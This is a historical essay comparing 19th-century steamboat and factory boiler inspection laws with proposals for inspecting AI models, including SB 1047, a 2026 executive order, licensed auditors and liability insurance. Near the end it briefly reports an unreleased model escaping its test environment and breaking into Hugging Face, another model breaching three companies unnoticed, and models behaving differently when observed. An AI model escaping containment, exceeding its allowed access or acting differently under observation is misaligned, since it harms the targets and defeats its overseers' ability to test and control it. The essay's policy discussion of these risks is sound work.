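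Governments did sometimes protect workers from boilers. The Senate Committee on Commerce reported in 1840 that France, Holland and Belgium had strict rules for engines on land as well as at sea. The American locomotive law of 1911 protected railroad employees, who died far more often than passengers.

The best evidence on whether passengers made inspection politically easier comes from the American rivers, where passenger and freight boats had the same kind of boilers, the same federal licences and many of the same engineers. Congress put passenger boats under the strong inspection law in 1852 but left freight boats out until 1866, even though some of their owners were asking for inspection by 1855. Carrying passengers therefore probably brought the law forward by about fourteen years. But organised opposition could outweigh this effect. Ferries also carried passengers, yet they stayed outside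 the strong law until 1864 because their owners had fought to keep them out.

### Knowledge, power and paperwork

Legislators could require inspection without agreeing on why boilers burst. The Philadelphia panel of 1817 proposed pressure tests although it had not settled the cause, and Congress passed both steamboat laws while engineers were still arguing about it. By 1870, British witnesses agreed that bad construction and misuse caused most explosions, but Parliament still declined to act.

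The hydrostatic test was cheap, and it could find a weak boiler even when no one knew what had weakened it. But R. H. Thurston, an engineering professor who blew up boilers to study them, concluded in 1871 that a boiler could burst at a lower pressure than it had survived in the test. The test made a law like that of 1852 workable, but it was available long before Congress had a majority for one. In 1840, a Senate committee called hydrostatic pressure "the only practicable mode" of testing a boiler's strength, but Congress did not require the test until 1852.

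Legal power alone did not bring about inspection. Parliament could have regulated any boiler in Britain. American states had authority over the factories within their borders, but most used it weakly. Congress had a weaker claim over factories, especially after the Supreme Court held in United States v. E. C. Knight (1895) that manufacturing was not itself interstate commerce. This partly explains why Congress required inspection of boats and locomotives but not mills. But Congress had clear authority over steamboats from 1824, when the Court decided Gibbons v. Ogden, and took 28 years to pass a strong safety law.

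Inspection was much easier to start where a licence already existed. Congress could add conditions to the licences that steamboats already carried, but factory owners needed no licence for their boilers. The British civil engineer Robert Rawlinson told the Home Office in 1866 that there was "no official recognition of steam boilers", and that people could put them anywhere. They stood under pavements and in the kitchens of hotels and clubs, so a government would have had to find them before it could inspect them.

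Locomotives had no federal licence either, but the Interstate Commerce Commission already supervised the companies that owned them, and the engines were hard to hide. So a licence may be just one way of meeting a broader condition. Inspection is easier to begin when officials already know who the owners are.

No British department wanted to inspect boilers on land. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that this was the other's responsibility. Coroners who asked for an engineer to help at an inquest got different answers. In 1870 the Board sent its surveyor to a coroner in Portsmouth, but another in Barnstaple learned that the Treasury would not pay.

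### Who wanted inspection?

In the United States, engineers' associations and western steamboat owners had lobbied for the 1852 Act. In Britain, organised owners opposed government inspection. Their Manchester association offered inspection without government, and insurers would have lost business to government inspectors. Bartrip thinks the association almost certainly delayed government intervention.

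British workers were slow to organise over boiler safety. No trade-union official gave evidence to the select committee of 1870–71. In 1875 the Trades Union Congress, the unions' national body, voted for the government to examine and certify the men who tended boilers. One delegate later said that compulsory inspection alone "would not satisfy the working-classes", because it could not prevent an individual's carelessness. The unions claimed that employers opposed certificates because certified men would cost more. American steamboat engineers had wanted licences partly because licensed men would be paid more.

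Bartrip suggests that British unions were slow to act on boiler explosions because the explosions were spread across many industries, so no single union had much reason to campaign about them. The two American federal laws fit this explanation. Steamboat engineers were a single trade, gathered in a few river ports, and a burst boiler was likely to kill them first. Locomotive crews were in the same position. They also had national unions, and the firemen's magazine reported on the inspection bill in 1910. Sawmill hands and mill girls had no comparable organisation, and the men who tended factory boilers worked alone or in pairs across thousands of firms.

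Laws passed without support from within the industry are also harder to find than laws passed without the other conditions. In 1842 Parliament passed a mining law backed by inspection, despite the argument that owners would prevent accidents out of self-interest. The law seems to have been imposed from outside, although some mine owners may have favoured it. Support within the industry was not enough by itself, as the long delay over freight boats shows.

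### Laws that failed first

The 1838 Act gave reformers an inspection system to improve. People could describe its inspectors' failures, and the engineers and owners it annoyed had a reason to go to Congress. The Senate committee was already criticising the inspectors in March 1840, when it estimated that steamboat accidents had killed about 200 people in the past year, more than usual, but Congress did not replace the system until 1852.

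Britain acted faster on steamers at sea. In 1848 Henry Labouchere, the president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons he was unsure whether his power to order inspections covered every steamer. Parliament passed a stronger Act in 1851.

On land, weak laws could persist for decades. Scientific American believed in 1869 that most American states already had some supervision of boilers, but thought it so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing". The yearly reports produced under Britain's 1882 Act mostly described explosions and seldom suggested reforms. Parliament's next boiler law, in 1890, only extended the Act's inquiries to more kinds of boiler. A weak law seems to lead to a strong one when someone counts its failures and has a reason to complain about them.

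### Rival explanations

John Burke argues that public anger and expert opinion brought about enlightened reform. His account fits the order of events on American rivers fairly well but fits Britain badly. British engineers knew at least as much about boilers as American ones, and the select committee heard them at length. Fairbairn, one of the most eminent, had founded his association partly to keep the government out. Experts influenced what the laws contained, but they did not always want a law.

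Langlois and colleagues think that Congress was reacting to spectacular accidents. They quote Louis Hunter's view that "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators more than any calculation of risk. They also cite the 1980s, when Americans believed that flying was becoming more dangerous although it was becoming safer. The many deaths in each steamboat explosion support this explanation, as does the long neglect of factories. But it does not explain the locomotive law or British indifference to the explosion of 1862. Even if fear moved Congress, it did not necessarily overreact, and the 1852 Act seems to have been useful.

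Industry self-interest best explains the details of the laws, such as the exemption for ferries. In 1864 Fairbairn suggested that the British government investigate explosions and publish the results, and the 1882 Act did much the same. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, was a cotton-mill owner who had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association. But this explanation can fit any outcome, because one can always say that owners wanted a law that passed or blocked one that failed. It is only convincing where there is independent evidence of lobbying, such as the steamboat engineers' petitions and the insurers' trip to London in 1869.

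Bartrip offers a fourth explanation, that governments turned to inspectors because the courts had failed to protect people from new machines. An engineer told the select committee in 1871 that he knew of no case against a steam user under the law that let families sue over a death. A boilermaker told it that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". American steamboat passengers had done little better in court. The failure of the courts may explain why people asked for inspection, but not why some of them got it, because factory workers fared at least as badly in court as passengers.

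### What the cases can support

The comparison covers about as many conditions as cases, so it cannot rank the conditions by importance. For example, British passenger steamers and British factories differed in their victims, in the paperwork their owners already faced and in whether private inspectors were available, and any of these differences could explain the different laws. Nearly every condition has an exception among the cases, and one exception is enough to show that a condition is not always necessary. The exceptions are least convincing for legal power and support from within the trade. Alabama's steamboat law, for instance, is weak evidence that inspection can do without legal power, because states struggled to enforce such laws.

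Legislatures also copied one another. A congressional committee took its 1824 proposals from a British report, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Steam Navigation Act 1862* repeats whole phrases of the British Act of 1851. A country that could borrow an existing law did not need disasters or engineers' associations of its own, so we can learn little from its Act about what made the first laws possible.

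The historian Oliver MacDonagh argued that Victorian governments stepped in when a situation became "intolerable". Bartrip repeats Jenifer Hart's objection that nobody can test this, because any problem Parliament left alone was by definition tolerable. Claims about what was "politically possible" are just as untestable if the only evidence is that a law passed. Bills that narrowly passed or failed are better evidence, and the fate of several depended on how much time was left in the session. The American bill of 1824 and the British bill of 1871 ran out of time, while the Acts of 1838 and 1852 passed in the last days of a session.

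## What lessons for AI have been drawn from the steamboat laws, and do they hold?

Engineers were comparing computers with exploding boilers decades before anyone proposed to inspect AI models. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, Leveson (1992) warned software engineers that their field was repeating the history of steam, at a time when computers were taking over the controls of aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical machines. She pointed out that steam engines had improved faster than the boilers that fed them, just as computer hardware was improving faster than anyone's ability to write reliable programs for it.

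One of Leveson's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Other machines of its type had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevented a dangerous dose, but the Therac-25's designers left them out because they trusted software to prevent one. By Leveson's count, seven accidents with massive overdoses followed between 1985 and 1987 before the company put hardware devices back. She preferred the approach of Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, whose reactor shutdown program had about 6,000 lines, compared with 100,000 in a British program under review at the time.

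Leveson took much of her steamboat history from John Burke, so she credits the 1852 Act with correcting the problem. Later estimates show that explosions per mile had already fallen by 90 percent before the Act passed. This barely weakens her argument, because she was mainly asking engineers for better science. Langlois and colleagues also thought that federal research might have done more for safety than federal rules.

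Her explanation of why safety devices failed is only partly right. She blamed a poor understanding of boilers, but Cadwallader Evans's safety guard used the closed tube that came out of careful experiments in Philadelphia. As Bernhardt shows, the guard failed because its alloy was unreliable and because engineers disabled it. Her point that designers forget the people who will use a device fits this failure better. She describes an airline that gave its maintenance staff an expert system, a program meant to imitate a specialist's judgement. Maintenance got worse because the staff stopped making their own decisions. It improved again once the program gave only information, and only when someone asked.

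Leveson was wary of regulation, warning that badly written standards could shift responsibility from manufacturers to government agencies, the same objection William Redfield made to steamboat inspection in the 1830s. She also thought that standards naming a particular technique would soon be out of date, and preferred general criteria applied by competent people.

### The vetoed California bill

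*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, which Keith Lindsey wrote as a law student at Washington University, makes the fullest case for specific rules. Its main subject is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and required their developers to assess the risks and be able to shut the models down completely. A state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models would have worked out many of the details.

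Lindsey argues that this repeated the mistake of the 1838 Act, which told inspectors to certify boilers as "sound" without defining the word. He concludes from the steamboat laws that legislators should write detailed rules, that a central body of experts should apply them, and that the rules should cover how people use a technology as well as how they build it.

SB 1047 was closer to the 1871 Act than to the 1838 Act. The 1838 Act left each inspector to decide what "sound" meant, and no official could settle the question for all of them. SB 1047 would have given a named agency and board the job of settling what its standards meant. The 1871 Act, which Lindsey admires, similarly made the supervising inspectors' rules binding.

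The 1838 Act also had faults other than vagueness. It required no pressure test, and it let owners pay their inspectors and often choose them. Lindsey doesn't discuss the fees, but a precise definition of a sound boiler would have helped little while the fees rewarded inspectors for leniency.

Detailed rules could also fail, as the 1852 Act's rule on fusible alloy did. The rule on working pressure lasted better because it scaled the limit to each boiler's dimensions to account for the stress in the iron.

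The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 was precise but did not track how dangerous a model was. The bill would have covered a model only if its training exceeded both that cost and 10^26 operations. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26-operation run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would drop below $100 million in 2025, so powerful models would have escaped the bill as computing became cheaper. From 2027, the state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. An early draft would also have covered models that could be expected to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, but its sponsors removed that clause under political pressure.

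The steamboat record gives limited support to Lindsey's argument for a central body. Explosions fell most sharply in 1853, when nine supervising inspectors shared the work with nobody in charge of them. Lindsey blames the Sultana disaster of 1865 partly on the lack of a central authority, but the army had set aside the passenger limit, and Vicksburg had no inspector to examine the patched boiler. Congress gave the inspectors a single head in 1871, yet the General Slocum still had rotten life preservers when it burned in 1904.

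His lesson about use is sounder, although he credits it to the wrong law. He writes that the 1852 Act left licensed crews free to run their boats much as they liked, apart from the pressure limit and a ban on tampering with safety equipment. But the Act also punished engineers for letting boiler water run low, limited deck passengers on long routes and let a pilot stop the boat in fog. The 1838 Act had also regulated use, by requiring crews to open the safety valve at stops, and that rule may have caused explosions.

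Lindsey also calls the Henry Clay disaster of July 1852 an explosion, and presents the 1852 Act as a hasty response to it. The boat was in fact lost to a fire, and in *The Henry Clay*, his charge to a grand jury that September, the federal judge Betts told jurors to ask whether neglect had caused the "loss by fire". *Burning of the Henry Clay Near Yonkers*, a print published by Nathaniel Currier and held by the Metropolitan Museum of Art, shows passengers jumping from the stern. Congress had been redrafting the law for about two years before the fire, so the Act was not a hasty response to it. The Act was detailed largely because engineers and owners had worked under a bad law for fourteen years and knew what was wrong with it.

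### Regulating effects instead of machines

In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, opposes regulating AI as a technology, which he compares to regulating the wind. He argues that governments left railroad tracks and switches alone and regulated the effects of railroads, such as the rates they charged and the safety of their workers. He would regulate AI's effects the same way, through every branch of government that deals with them, because no single agency could cover them all.

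The history of steamboats doesn't fit this argument well. In 1838 Congress tried regulating effects, through manslaughter charges and lawsuits after explosions, and achieved little. The 1852 Act regulated the machine itself, down to the thickness of the boiler plate, and seems to have worked better. Even on the railroads, Congress ordered inspection of locomotive boilers in 1911.

Wheeler's argument about breadth is stronger. A boiler inspector knew what a boiler was for, whereas one AI model can write letters, review contracts or break into computers. Congress also required inspections of boilers on boats but not of the same kind of boiler in mills, so even the steamboat laws depended partly on how the machine was used. But Wheeler assumed that thinking machines were not on the horizon, so he set aside dangers that many of the 2026 proposals address.

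The other standard warning comes from the British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of every road locomotive with a red flag. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats the flag as a case of regulators applying what they knew about horses to cars. It warns that AI regulators may likewise borrow methods from other technologies, miss the real risks and give the public a false sense of security.

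Lindsey's longer account of the law weakens this reading. Parliament was dealing with steam traction engines of up to fourteen tons, which frightened horses and had already caused deaths. It limited them to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. The law became absurd because Parliament kept the flag requirement for decades and applied it to light motor cars, which did not exist in 1865. The lesson is that rules need revising, and the steamboat inspectors met yearly to revise theirs. Borrowed methods can also work, as with the pressure test that Philadelphia's panel took from gunmakers.

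### Who could inspect AI in late 2026?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

The United States relies mostly on AI developers' consent to have their models inspected. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an earlier version gave the government up to 90 days, but the White House delayed signing for fear of slowing American companies in their race with China. The final order allows 30 days. Tom's Hardware notes that it creates no licence and requires no approval before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects officials to build on the work of CAISI,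 a federal centre for AI standards that already tests models under voluntary agreements.

Other proposals would use private inspectors. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would report to federal officials (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Virginia is studying the idea. A California bill that would have offered certified developers protection from lawsuits failed.

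AI lacks several of the conditions that helped boiler inspection. There is no licence to attach rules to, though officials at least know whom to inspect. According to a 2023 article that Lindsey cites, five companies did most AI model development. Knowing whom to inspect becomes harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. These copies could be hard to find, like the boilers that British owners put in kitchens and under pavements.

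AI has also had no disaster like the Moselle explosion. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The flyingpenguin blog post *No Brakes, No Speed*, which is about AI safety rules, reports that Anthropic then found that its own model had breached three companies, unnoticed for months. These were serious failures, but there were no reported deaths.

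AI also has no failed inspection law to improve on. SB 1047 never took effect, so its supporters and opponents can argue only about what it might have done. The voluntary reviews could fill this gap, because if a model caused serious harm after the government had examined it, Congress would have a specific failure to investigate, as it did after the 1838 law.

### What would take the place of the hydrostatic test?

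The hydrostatic test was cheap, and it measured the property that mattered, whether the iron would hold.

According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the 2026 order directs officials to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They will use it to decide which models the order covers. This is like measuring how much steam a boiler can raise. An inspector would still need to find out whether the shell can withstand the pressure.

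The nearest equivalent to the pressure test is adversarial testing, in which experts try harder than ordinary users would to make a model do something harmful. A boiler that passed its pressure test had a known margin over its working pressure, but testers can't calculate a similar margin for a model that resisted a thousand attacks. Lindsey notes that OpenAI's own testers missed abilities that appeared after it released GPT-4. He also cites a proof that even simple properties of a neural network can be so hard to verify that nobody knows an efficient general method.

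Inspectors could test boilers safely with cold water, but testing an AI model can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing a model, so AI inspectors may need strong containment before they start. A boiler also behaves the same whether or not it is being watched, but testers cannot assume that an AI model does.

### Who pays the inspector?

Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives them a much better view than an inspector who visits once a year. But they are there with the companies' consent, which the companies could withdraw. Lindsey suggests a stronger model from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at nuclear plants but report to the commission's regional administrators.

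Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks the licensed auditors in the current bills have a weakness that the steamboat inspectors of 1838 also had, though he compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Developers would usually choose and pay their auditor, so an auditor who was too strict would lose clients. The government could revoke lax auditors' licences, but Weil replies that it would need the expertise it was relying on auditors to provide.

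He would make developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that passed a dangerous company would have to pay for the damage, so it would have reason to inspect carefully. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also favours insurance, combined with licensed auditors, and describes insurance as a safety regulator for every transformative technology since steam.

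That description is too generous for steamboats, because their insurance protected owners and not passengers, as a Senate committee complained in 1840. On land, insurers inspected boilers with some success, but mainly for the more careful owners, and some British insurers lobbied against government inspection. Weil's proposal would address some of these problems, because compulsory insurance would include careless firms and would have to pay victims. But insurers could well lobby against government inspection again.

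Congress took a simpler approach in 1852 by putting inspectors on salaries and no longer letting steamboat owners choose among them. A legislature could do the same with AI by charging developers a fee and having officials assign the auditors. The officials would still need expertise, but choosing an auditor takes less of it than testing a model. The 1852 rule that kept inspectors out of cases in which they had an interest would be harder to apply in AI, because so many of the experts work for a few rival companies.

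Some supporters of inspection go further and say it speeds up the adoption of a technology. The flyingpenguin post argues that steam power spread because the boiler codes that followed the Brockton factory explosion of 1905 let owners trust boilers they had not built. The history of steamboats does not support this, since traffic on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, before strong inspection began. It does suggest that inspection need not slow a technology much, because traffic kept growing under the 1852 pressure limit, which owners had predicted would lead to month-long trips.

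Steamboat owners had an advantage over AI developers because no foreign boat could take their trade on the Ohio by running at a higher pressure. The White House, by contrast, worried that even a voluntary review of AI would help China.

### Accidents that stay small

Each boiler explosion destroyed a boat or two and killed about ten people on average. There were about 246 on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852, so Congress, engineers and owners had many chances to learn from them. Leveson noted in 1992 that people might not get as many chances with computers that control dangerous systems, where "even a few accidents may be disastrous".

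Many AI harms resemble boiler explosions in this respect. Weil reports that insurers already cover losses from chatbot errors and from fraud that uses faked voices or video. Such losses are frequent enough for an insurer to learn how to price them, so the steamboat record is a fair guide to these harms.

The steamboat case is a poor guide to the worst harms feared from AI, such as an engineered epidemic. Weil points out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no insurer could pay. A company facing a claim that large would go bankrupt, so the threat of one adds little to its caution. He suggests making all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, so that each has a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

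He also wants courts to impose heavy damages after near misses, based on the size of the disaster that almost happened. The 1852 Act applied a small version of this idea by fining engineers for low water even if nothing exploded.
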